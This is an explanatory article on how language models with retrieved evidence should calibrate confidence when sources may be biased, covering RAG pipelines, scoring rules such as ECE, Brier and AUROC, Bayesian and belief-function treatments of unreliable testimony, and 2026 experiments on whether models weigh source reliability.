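# Teaching language models to widen uncertainty when their evidence sources may be biased

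## Confidence, calibration and retrieved evidence

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Many question-answering systems search for documents on the subject and give them to such a model along with the question, and the model then writes an answer. This keeps answers current and lets readers check them. However, flaws in the documents carry over into the answer, and the confidence attached to it should take that into account.

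Suppose a user asks such a system whether most adults in a certain city support a planned congestion charge. The search returns four pages. A newspaper article from five years ago puts support at 38%. A group campaigning for the charge polled its own mailing list and found 71%. Two news sites give 56%, both taken from the same consultancy's report. Three of the four pages show majority support, but the two news sites rely on one survey, the campaigners asked people who had already signed up to their cause, and the newspaper's figure may be out of date. How sure should the model be that the answer is yes? It could report 90%, 60%, or whatever probability it would have given before the search.

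### From documents to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave this technique its name, usually shortened to RAG. They separated two kinds of memory. Parametric memory, or stored knowledge, is what training leaves in the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. Non-parametric memory is an outside index of documents (in their case Wikipedia, cut into 21 million pieces), which an operator can update without training the model again. A typical system goes through roughly the stages that Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, lay out:

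1. Indexing. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts each document into chunks. An embedding model converts every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.
2. Query preparation. The system may rewrite the question, expand it or split it up, because questions rarely share the wording of the passages that answer them.
3. Retrieval. The system converts the question into a vector too and fetches the chunks nearest to it. Many systems also run a search for exact words, which does better on names and identifiers.
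4. Reranking and trimming. Another model may reorder the candidates, and drop or shorten some of them.
5. Generation. The system pastes the remaining passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model writes its answer.

In agentic versions, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so the later steps may repeat many times.

Nearness between vectors measures whether a passage is about the question, and none of these steps has to test whether the passage is true. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, point out that chunks close together are more likely to be retrieved together, so the model will tend to receive two rewrites of one consultancy's figures at once. Dates and authors can also get lost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises builders to keep timestamps and authorship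 as metadata when they index a document. Otherwise, the model may receive the old newspaper article as an undated paragraph and have only its wording to date it by.

In one of the original designs by Lewis and colleagues, the weight that each passage gets is explicit:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ a retrieved passage and $y$ an answer. If each of the four pages has a weight of 0.25, and the model, based on a single page, would give yes a probability of 0.20 for the newspaper article, 0.95 for the campaign page and 0.80 for either news site, the weighted sum is 0.69. Removing one of the duplicate sites and resetting the weights to a third each lowers the sum to 0.65. The weight $p(z \mid x)$ rises with the similarity between passage and question, so it measures relevance. No term in the formula represents how trustworthy the passage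 is. The simpler default today is to put all the passages into one prompt. The weighing then happens inside the network, and no single number records it.

Researchers only partly understand how a language model combines supplied text with its stored knowledge, but *ReDeEP* (2024) gives a usable short account. Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers that each add their output to a running internal state. Some attention heads copy information from the supplied text into that state. Feed-forward layers add stored knowledge; *ParamMute* (2025) likens them to a lookup table in which a pattern in the current state is the key and the associated knowledge is the value. Both contributions are added into the same state, so the answer doesn't show which parts came from the supplied text and which from stored knowledge.

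A model can combine retrieved text with knowledge from training even within a single phrase. When Lewis and colleagues' model wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, a retrieved document strongly influenced the word "Sun" in *The Sun Also Rises*. It had little influence on the rest of the title because the model's weights already contained those words. The model's answer about the congestion charge will likewise combine the four pages with whatever it learned in training about similar schemes elsewhere.

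### A probability, an interval or words

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, write the whole system as one function:

$$(\hat{a}, \hat{c}) = f(q, R(q, D))$$

The language model takes a question $q$ and the passages $R(q, D)$ that a retriever finds in a collection $D$, and returns an answer $\hat{a}$ with a confidence $\hat{c}$ between 0% and 100%.

A probability of this kind suits a question with a small set of possible answers, such as a 65% chance that most adults support the charge. A quantity is better expressed as a prediction interval, such as "between 42% and 63% of adults, with 90% confidence". *QuantSightBench* (2026) uses intervals because confidence methods built for multiple-choice answers don't carry over to continuous quantities. Most users, though, are given words such as "probably", "it seems" or "I'm not certain". These are hard to score unless someone ties them to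 numbers, which hasn't been done for a chatbot's words. Climate scientists have done this for theirs. In changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, "likely" means a probability from just over 66% up to 100%, with fuzzy boundaries.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups methods for estimating a model's confidence by whether they use token probabilities, the consistency of repeated answers, or the confidence the model states.

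**Token probabilities.** A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. The probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product

$$P(y) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token number $t$, given the prompt and the tokens already written.

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers smaller products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36, and the cube root is 0.71. This score depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, stress that the same answer gets different scores after a bare question and after a prompt that also asks for a confidence. Adding four retrieved pages changes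 the text before the answer much more.

**Repeated sampling** estimates a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measuring how much the answers vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and then measures the spread across groups with the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Eight answers of yes and two of no give $H = 0.50$, while ten of yes give zero. When the answer is a number, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the samples form a 90% interval. Sampling misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the four pages lead the model to answer yes every time, the entropy is zero however poor the pages are.

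**Stated confidence** is a number the model writes when prompted for one. This method works with any model, including those whose owners hide the token probabilities, and it can produce an interval as easily as a single probability.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated probabilities are not, or the reverse, and that users see only the text. They also distinguish uncertainty due to an ambiguous question (does "adults" include commuters from outside the city?) from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which better retrieval could reduce.

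### Scoring a model's confidence

Suppose two models answer the same ten yes/no questions. Model A assigns 90% confidence to five of its answers, four of which are right, and 60% to the other five, two of which are right. Model B assigns 60% to all ten and gets six right, so the models are equally accurate.

**Calibration** is agreement between confidence and the rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

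$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence. Of a hundred answers at 80%, eighty should be right.

- Model A: right 80% of the time when it states 90%, and 40% when it states 60%, so overconfident in both groups.
- Model B: right 60% of the time when it states 60%, so perfectly calibrated.

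For intervals, the corresponding quantity is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *LLMs are Overconfident*, where nominal 99% intervals should contain the truth 99% of the time. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) instead defines coverage as the share of the model's own sampled answers that fall inside the interval. This tests whether the interval describes the model's answers, but not whether those answers are right.

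**Expected calibration error (ECE)** condenses calibration into one number. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

- Model A: 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.
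- Model B: |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.

So the model that did not distinguish between its answers gets the better score, which is one reason not to rely on ECE alone.

**Sharpness** supplies part of what is missing. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define it as the concentration of the forecasts, a property of the forecasts only: one can compute it without knowing what happened. For intervals it's the average width, so intervals of 50–62% and 40–60% average 16 points. For yes/no answers a simple measure is the average variance that the stated probabilities imply, where lower is sharper:

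$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i(1 - \hat{p}_i)$$

- Model A: 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.165.
- Model B: 0.24.

Gneiting and colleagues aim for forecasts that are as sharp as calibration allows. Sharpness alone is not a virtue, since a model that always claims certainty is as sharp as possible. They give the example of a forecaster who issues the long-run climate average every day. These forecasts are calibrated, but much wider than those of a colleague who looks at today's weather.

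**The Brier score** depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

- Model A: (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225.
- Model B: (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

Model A now comes out slightly ahead, because it gains more from separating right answers from wrong ones than it loses from overconfidence. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected score is $(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$. Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when $p = q$. Someone who believes 60% and reports 90% therefore expects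 a worse score, 0.33 instead of 0.24.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring rule that would not tempt forecasters to game it, and wrote that anyone who forecast only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The original version sums over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. In the paper's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

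**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat{c}^{+} > \hat{c}^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{c}^{+} = \hat{c}^{-})$$

- Model A: of 24 right–wrong pairs, 12 are in the correct order and 10 are ties, so (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.
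- Model B: every pair is a tie, so 0.5, the value for confidence that carries no information.

The interpretation comes from radiology, where *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) applied it to ranking diseased patients above healthy ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not their level. Subtracting 0.1 from each of Model A's stated confidences leaves its AUROC at 0.71 but lowers its ECE from 0.15 to 0.05.

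These numbers are all averages over many questions, so they can hide the cases with bad evidence. For example, a model might state 80% confidence in every answer. Three quarters of its answers rely on sound pages, and 90% of those are right. The other quarter rely on flawed pages, and only half of those are right. The model is right 80% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated on average, but it is overconfident by 30 points on the flawed pages. Detecting this requires scoring the flawed cases separately, and to do that someone has to decide what counts as a flaw.

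### Four defects in retrieved evidence

The congestion-charge pages contain four:

- **Contradiction:** pages support answers that cannot all be right, such as 56% and 71% for the same city's adults.
- **Shared origin:** several pages repeat one underlying report, and together they carry little more information than one of them.
- **Age:** a page was correct when someone wrote it, and the world has changed since.
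- **Political skew:** the people behind a figure differ politically, as a group, from the people the question is about.

Liu and colleagues instead classify passages by their relation to the correct answer. A gold passage supports it, a counterfactual passage supports a wrong answer, and the remaining passages are either on the topic but insufficient or irrelevant. Applying this scheme requires knowing the correct answer, as an experimenter does. A model in use has to rely on clues such as a date, a publisher's name or a suspiciously similar sentence on two sites. The two schemes also don't correspond, since the campaign group's page could be gold if most adults do support the charge. The defects also affect estimates differently. A survey of 500 randomly chosen adults has random error that tends to shrink as the sample grows, whereas replies from the campaign's mailing list would probably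 still lean towards the charge if ten times as many people on it replied.

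## When a biased source should widen an estimate and when it should move it

Suppose 500 people on the campaigners' mailing list answered the poll, and 71% supported the congestion charge. If they were a random sample of the city's adults, the model would only have to allow for random error, which has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a 90% interval would run from 68% to 74%. But people join such a list because they like the charge. How the model should allow for this bias depends on what information it has about it.

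| What the model knows about the bias | What it should do | 90% interval for support |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | Nothing | 68–74% |
| The list overstates support by 15 points | Correct | 53–59% |
| The list may be off by 10 points or so in either direction | Widen | 54–88% |
| The list overstates support by somewhere between 0 and 20 points | Correct and widen | 51–71% |

A known bias calls for a correction: the whole interval moves down by 15 points and stays as narrow as before. A bias of unknown size and direction gives no reason to move the interval either way, so the interval only gets wider. (The figures assume that the bias follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points.)

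The size of the mailing list's bias is unknown, but its direction is known, because it is hard to see how a list of supporters could understate support. If every overstatement from 0 to 20 points is equally likely, the midpoint moves from 71% to 61%. The lower end of the interval drops by 16 points and the upper end by only 4, so the interval widens only downward. Pollsters can estimate such biases from past elections, but a campaign's mailing list rarely has a comparable record.

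### Why more replies don't help

Let $\theta$ be the true level of support, $b$ the bias that all $n$ replies share, and $e_i$ the random error in reply $i$. Each reply is $x_i = \theta + b + e_i$, and their average is

$$\bar{x} = \theta + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Averaging doesn't change $b$, since it is the same in every reply. The random errors are independent, so their variances add up. If each has variance $\sigma^2$, their sum has variance $n\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $b$, which represents the model's uncertainty about the bias. As long as the bias is unrelated to the random errors, the error of the average has variance

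$$\text{Var}(\bar{x} - \theta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \tau^2$$

Only the first term shrinks as $n$ grows. For replies scored 100 for yes and 0 for no, $\sigma$ is about 45 points here. With 500 replies and a $\tau$ of 10 points, the random part has a standard deviation of 2.0 points and the total is 10.2. With 5,000 replies, the random part would fall to 0.6, but the total would fall only to 10.0.

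The same formula applies to web pages that are biased in the same direction for the same reason, so the effective number of sources can be far below the number of pages. If each page's bias were independent, averaging would reduce the error from bias too, and the second term would be $\tau^2/n$.

A model usually has evidence besides the poll. Suppose surveys in comparable cities suggest support of 50%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. If the model ignores the bias, the poll gets 94% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it allows for a bias with a standard deviation of 10 points, the poll's weight falls to 38%, and the estimate becomes 58% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

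So even a bias of unknown direction moves the estimate when the model has an earlier estimate to rely on. The widening is also limited in this calculation, because the standard deviation never exceeds the 8 points the model started with, however large $\tau$ is.

### A yes/no question

Take a question with only two possible answers: does the council plan to double the charge next year? Based on what other councils have done, the model puts this at 10%. It then retrieves a page that says yes. Let $p$ be the rate at which the page's source says yes when the claim is true, and $q$ the rate when it is false. By Bayes' rule,

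$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.10\,p}{0.10\,p + 0.90\,q}$$

- **An even-handed local paper** says yes in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones. Its yes raises the probability to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%.
- **A group of opponents of the charge** announces plans to double it almost regardless of the facts, in 95% of true cases and 90% of false ones. Its yes leaves the probability at 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.81) = 10.5%.
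- **An unsigned page** is equally likely to come from either. The averaged rates are 87.5% and 55%, which give 0.0875 / (0.0875 + 0.495) = 15%.

A yes from the unsigned page gives a probability below the midpoint of 10.5% and 31%, which is about 21%, because the yes is also evidence about who wrote the page. Over true and false cases together, the paper says yes 26% of the time and the opponents 90.5% of the time, so after a yes there is a 78% chance that the opponents wrote the page.

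Discounting the source moves the model's probability back towards 10%, where it was before the model read the page. In this example, the probability of no rises from 69% to 85%, and the forecast becomes sharper, with the variance $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ falling from 0.21 to 0.13. A model that responded to every doubt by moving towards 50% would move in the wrong direction here.

Now suppose the opponents say no, conceding that the council has no such plan. They do this in only 5% of true cases and 10% of false ones, so their no is twice as likely when the claim is false, and the probability falls to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.09) = 5.3%. Their yes is weaker evidence, because it is only 1.06 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. A statement against a source's leaning or interest is stronger evidence because the source so rarely makes one when it is wrong. A no from the even-handed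 paper would lower the probability further, to 2.7%. A no from an unsigned page would lower it to 3.0%, since there would be an 89% chance that the paper wrote it.

This depends on the concession being sincere. If the opponents sometimes made false concessions to look fair, and so said "no" in 10% of true cases as well, their "no" would be uninformative.

All of these calculations condition on the fact that a source said something, rather than on what it said being true. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), illustrates the difference with a well-known puzzle. A prison will execute one of three inmates, Art, Bob or Carl, and Art thinks each is equally likely. A guard, who may not reveal Art's fate, agrees to name one inmate who will go free, and names Carl. If Art just crosses Carl off the list, his chance of execution seems to rise from a third to a half. But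 it would have risen just as much if the guard had named Bob, so this reasoning must be wrong.

Art should instead ask how likely the guard was to name Carl in each case. If the guard would choose at random between Bob and Carl when Art is the condemned one, Art's chance of being condemned stays at a third and Bob's rises to two thirds. Shafer warns that people who condition on whatever information comes along may be manipulated by those who supply it. Campaigners can exploit this by publishing only the polls that suit them. Every figure may be accurate, but the model also has to consider whether they would have published an unfavourable one.

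### Older theories of doubtful testimony

Philosophers and statisticians worked on unreliable witnesses and instruments long before language models existed. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, review several approaches. One extends the yes/no calculation to any number of independent sources with the same rates $p$ and $q$. If a claim has prior probability $h$, then after $n$ reports of yes and $m$ of no its probability is

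$$\frac{h}{h + (1-h)\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{n}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)^{m}}$$

When $p = q$, both fractions equal 1, and no number of reports changes the estimate. For the opponents of the charge, $p$ and $q$ are nearly equal. Ten independent groups with the same rates as theirs, all saying yes, would raise the probability from 10% to only 16%, while two even-handed papers also saying yes would raise it to 64%.

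In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) treat the source's reliability as a separate unknown. In their model, a source is either reliable, meaning always right, or a randomiser that says yes at a fixed rate regardless of the truth. It reports on consequences of a hypothesis, which are more likely if the hypothesis is true. In their basic example, one yes from a source with a 50% chance of being reliable raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%.

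Surprisingly, they find that a second yes from the same source, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose a website claims that most of the city's motorists support the congestion charge, and then that most of its shopkeepers do too. Each claim has a 40% chance of being true if most adults support the charge, and a 10% chance if they don't. The site is equally likely to be reliable or to be a randomiser that says yes 90% of the time, whatever the truth. Starting from 50%, the claim about motorists raises the probability that most adults support the charge to 57%, but the claim about shopkeepers lowers it to 54%. Because both claims were unlikely to be true, hearing yes twice suggests that the site is a randomiser. The chance that it is reliable drops from 50% to 22% after the first claim and to 9% after the second.

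Repeating the same measurement always helps in their model. If an instrument would rarely give a positive result by chance, repeating its measurement can even be worth more than agreement from a second instrument (80% against 77% in one of their examples), because the repeat suggests that the first instrument's results aren't random. But each repeat has to be a new measurement, and a website that copies a consultancy's figure doesn't provide one.

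*A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) looks back on the 1976 book that set out Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions. In this theory, if a witness is reliable with probability 0.8, the testimony justifies a belief of 0.8 in what the witness says. The other 0.2 remains uncommitted and doesn't count as belief that the witness is wrong. Discounting a source moves more belief from the claim to the uncommitted part.

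In *Theory of belief functions*, Denœux gives the example of a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness who is drunk 20% of the time reports seeing a man leave in the dark. Denœux assigns 0.8 of the belief to "Peter or John" and the other 0.2 to "any of the three". None goes to Mary alone, because the testimony contains no evidence against her in particular.

Shafer finds the simplest rules of this kind in the work of George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop. If two independent witnesses, each 0.8 reliable, report the same event, the belief is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.96$. If one of them only passes on what the other said, it is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Both news sites in the congestion-charge example are passing on what the consultancy said, so they are not independent witnesses, though they may look like it.

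Belief functions and Bayes' rule can agree when there is a prior. Suppose a source with a 50% chance of being reliable says yes to a claim with a prior of 10%. Haenni and Hartmann's general formula, which builds on Shafer's theory, gives 18%, and so does Bayes' rule if an unreliable source would say yes whether or not the claim is true. If the source is certainly unreliable, both give 10%. They differ when there is no prior. After a worthless source's report, belief functions assign zero belief to both the claim and its negation, whereas a single probability has to be some number, often 50%.

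In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) distinguishes the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it, meaning how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. A ball drawn from an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls has a 50% chance of being white. So does a ball drawn from an urn whose mix is unknown, but that 50% has less weight.

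More evidence doesn't always narrow an estimate. In one of Keynes's examples, the data allow a quantity to be anything from 5 to 9, and further evidence then rules out 6 and 7. The typical error grows because the middle values are gone. Similarly, evidence that campaigners ran a poll can be a reason for a model to widen its estimate.

Weight also affects how far the next piece of evidence should move a probability. If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, a single head raises the chance of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises it only to 50.5%. A system that can run another search can use weight to decide whether to do so, since more searching is usually more worthwhile when a 50% estimate rests on almost nothing than when it rests on a hundred tosses. Keynes, however, doubted that weight had much practical use, and saw no clear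 principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence.

### A range instead of one number

The 15% for the unsigned page assumed even odds on who wrote it. If the model has no basis for those odds or any others, some philosophers and statisticians would use a set of probabilities, one for each choice of odds that the evidence allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reviews the arguments for and against this approach, called imprecise probability. Here, the model would report a range from 10.5% to 31%. This range differs from a prediction interval, such as 51–71% for public support, which comes from one probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity.

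The two approaches can give different advice. Suppose a shop owner would move out of the city if the chance of a doubled charge were above 20%. At 15% the owner should stay, but a range from 10.5% to 31% gives no clear answer because it includes probabilities on both sides of 20%. The owner might reasonably try to find out who wrote the page before deciding.

Many people seem to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a problem from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which would make sense if red were more likely than blue. But they also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which would make sense if red were less likely than blue. No single set of probabilities justifies both preferences, but a range from 0 to 2/3 for the probability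 of blue does, if people dislike betting on unknown odds.

There are several objections to using ranges:

- **Dilation.** A range can get wider whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose the model gives a claim 50%, and finds a page by someone who either always tells the truth or always states the opposite. The model has no idea which. If the page says yes, the range becomes 0–100%, and if it says no, the range also becomes 0–100%. The philosopher Roger White, who uses a similar case with a painted coin, objects that someone who knows they will end up at 0–100% should be there already. Defenders reply that each probability in the set has changed in a reasonable way. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, also argue that losing opinions after new evidence is rational on a much broader class of theories.
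- **Inertia.** A model that starts with a range of 0–100% for a claim will normally still have that range after any amount of inconclusive evidence. One reply is to start with a slightly narrower range, from which a model can learn.
- **Decisions.** Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. But with a range of 0–100% for heads, each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so it seems permissible to refuse both. Some decision rules for ranges do forbid this, as Elga later acknowledged, but those rules have odd consequences in other cases.
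- **Scoring.** No single-number score for ranges is strictly proper, so a forecaster whose honest answer is a range has no equivalent of the Brier score.

Shafer also mentions the practical complaint that someone with only a vague guess may find it harder to turn it into a whole family of distributions than into one precise guess.

Scoring is probably the biggest problem in training a language model to handle biased sources, because developers need some way to reward good forecasts. It seems better to ask the model for one probability and have it say separately that the number is based on thin evidence or on a guess about who wrote a page.

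### The argument for widening

The general argument that models should be less certain when their sources may be biased goes roughly like this:

1. A forecast should reflect every source of error.
2. Bias in the sources is a source of error.
3. The size of that bias is often unknown.
4. So forecasts based on possibly biased sources should be wider.

Premise 1 follows from wanting calibrated forecasts. Suppose the mailing-list poll has an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model allows only for random error. Its 90% intervals would then contain the truth about 26% of the time. But not every error calls for a wider interval. If the bias is known to be 15 points, the model should subtract it from the estimate.

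Whether premise 2 holds depends on the question. The campaigners' website may be a poor guide to public opinion but still be reliable on the date of the council's vote. Bias may also be too small to matter. If the question is whether support exceeds 40%, a poll showing 71% would have to be off by more than 30 points to give the wrong answer. If a source leans against the answer it reports, as the opponents who said no did, its bias is a reason for more confidence in that answer.

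Premise 3 is true of most web pages, but we usually know something about a bias. Often its direction is fairly clear, and then the conclusion is incomplete, because the estimate should move as well as widen. Someone also has to decide how much to widen it. For the mailing-list poll, a $\tau$ of 5 points gives a 90% interval of about ±9 points, while a $\tau$ of 20 gives ±33. The natural way to choose $\tau$ is to look at how wrong similar sources have been. Shafer points out that there may be several classes of similar cases, or no good one, so this choice can itself be a guess.

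Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on a fourth, that the forecast hasn't already allowed for the bias. A model may have learned in training that campaigners' polls run high, and its interval may already be wide for that reason. Widening it again would count the same bias twice. In the mailing-list example, this would raise the standard deviation from 10.2 points to 14.3, and 90% intervals would contain the truth 98% of the time. The extra width would make the forecasts less useful.

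A similar objection applies to models that are already underconfident. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to each answer in a group, and 80% of those answers are right. Its expected Brier score is 0.20. If training lowers its confidence to 55%, the score worsens to about 0.22, so telling such a model to be more cautious across the board would do harm.

These objections count more against widening every estimate than against widening particular ones. A model can be underconfident on average and still be overconfident when it relies on partisan pages. So a more defensible conclusion is that a model should adjust a forecast when it relies on a source whose bias could affect the answer and it hasn't yet allowed for that bias. If the forecast is an estimate of a quantity, the model should shift it to correct for the expected bias and widen it to cover the uncertainty about that bias. If the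 forecast is a yes/no probability, the model should move it back towards what it would have been without the source.

If a model's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time on questions with suspect sources, the model has already allowed for possible bias, and there is no reason to widen the intervals.

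## Recognising an unreliable source and acting on it

To adjust a forecast for a biased source, a model has to judge how reliable the source is and use that judgement in its answer. If asked directly, most current models would probably rate a campaign group's poll of its own mailing list as a poor guide to public opinion. The same models might still report 71% support for the congestion charge when that poll appears among other pages. In several 2026 experiments that tested the two abilities separately, many models could judge a source's reliability but failed to adjust their answers accordingly.

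### Good and bad news outlets

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, using a test set they call Learn2Discern. Each trial has three steps:

1. The model answers a question whose answer is a number, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984.
2. The researchers tell it that a named news outlet gave a particular answer. They produce this claim by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.
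3. The model answers again.

The 132 outlets came from a dataset that merges several existing ratings of news sites into one reliability score. The researchers chose 22 outlets for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity, to separate the effects of reliability and popularity. They paired claims with outlets regardless of quality, so a claim's accuracy did not indicate the quality of its source.

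Their main measure, source discernment, is the correlation between the size of the model's update and the reliability $S$ of the outlet:

$$\rho\,(|P_1 - P_2|,\; S)$$

Here $P_1$ is the first answer, $P_2$ is the second, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which would be 1 if larger updates always went with more reliable outlets and 0 if the two were unrelated. The scores ranged from 0.019 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.06 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-5, among the newest models in the study, scored 0.032. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability (0.07 against 0.03 overall), though both effects were tiny.

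This measure is distorted because updates are in each question's own units. A question whose answer is in the millions can produce a huge update whatever the outlet, so even a model that weighed outlets perfectly would score well below 1. A second measure avoids this by comparing only trials with the same question and multiplier. In those pairs, the models updated more for the more reliable outlet 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the models did treat reliable and unreliable outlets almost alike.

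To test whether the models distrusted all the claims because they were hearsay, the researchers told GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini in some trials that they had searched the web and verified what the outlet said. In other trials, the researchers presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, and no value was distinguishable from zero.

Newer models did get better at judging the claims themselves. GPT-5 updated more when a claim would bring it closer to the truth (a correlation of 0.22), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet updated less (−0.25). Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, but that judging an outlet requires knowing something about it.

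To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers prompted them to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving a second answer, and told them to update more for reliable outlets.

- **Misjudging sources.** The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the dataset's scores, so they had a moderately good idea of which outlets were reliable.
- **Failing to use the judgement.** The size of their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. Even after rating an outlet and reading an instruction to use the rating, they applied it only loosely.

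With this prompt, source discernment rose to 0.089, which is still very low. Because the prompt combines a rating with an instruction, we can't tell which helped. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating also raised source discernment, but it made the models update too much in general, and they abandoned more correct answers.

It isn't clear that a model should give the outlet much weight on questions like these. A site with a poor record on politics may copy a World Bank figure correctly, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility can depend on the claim. The users they surveyed wanted models to update more for reliable sources, but a low score on pupil-teacher ratios may be less of a failing than a low score on contested news.

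### Track records in the prompt

A model can't use an outlet's reputation without knowing it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, avoided this problem by putting the sources' track records in the prompt. They wrote 500 fictional cases in which two sources disagree, for example about which of two cabinets holds a reference binder. One source was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8.

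The researchers asked two questions in separate requests, so that the answer to one couldn't influence the other. Which source has the better record? And which cabinet does the evidence support better? They then swapped the two records and asked again. If source 1 says cabinet A and source 2 says cabinet B, the effect of the swap is

$$\Delta = P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{source 2 has the better record}) - P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{source 1 has the better record})$$

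A model that always sides with the better record scores 100 percentage points, and a model that ignores the records scores 0. These are some of the results on the 300 most tightly controlled cases:

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
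| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
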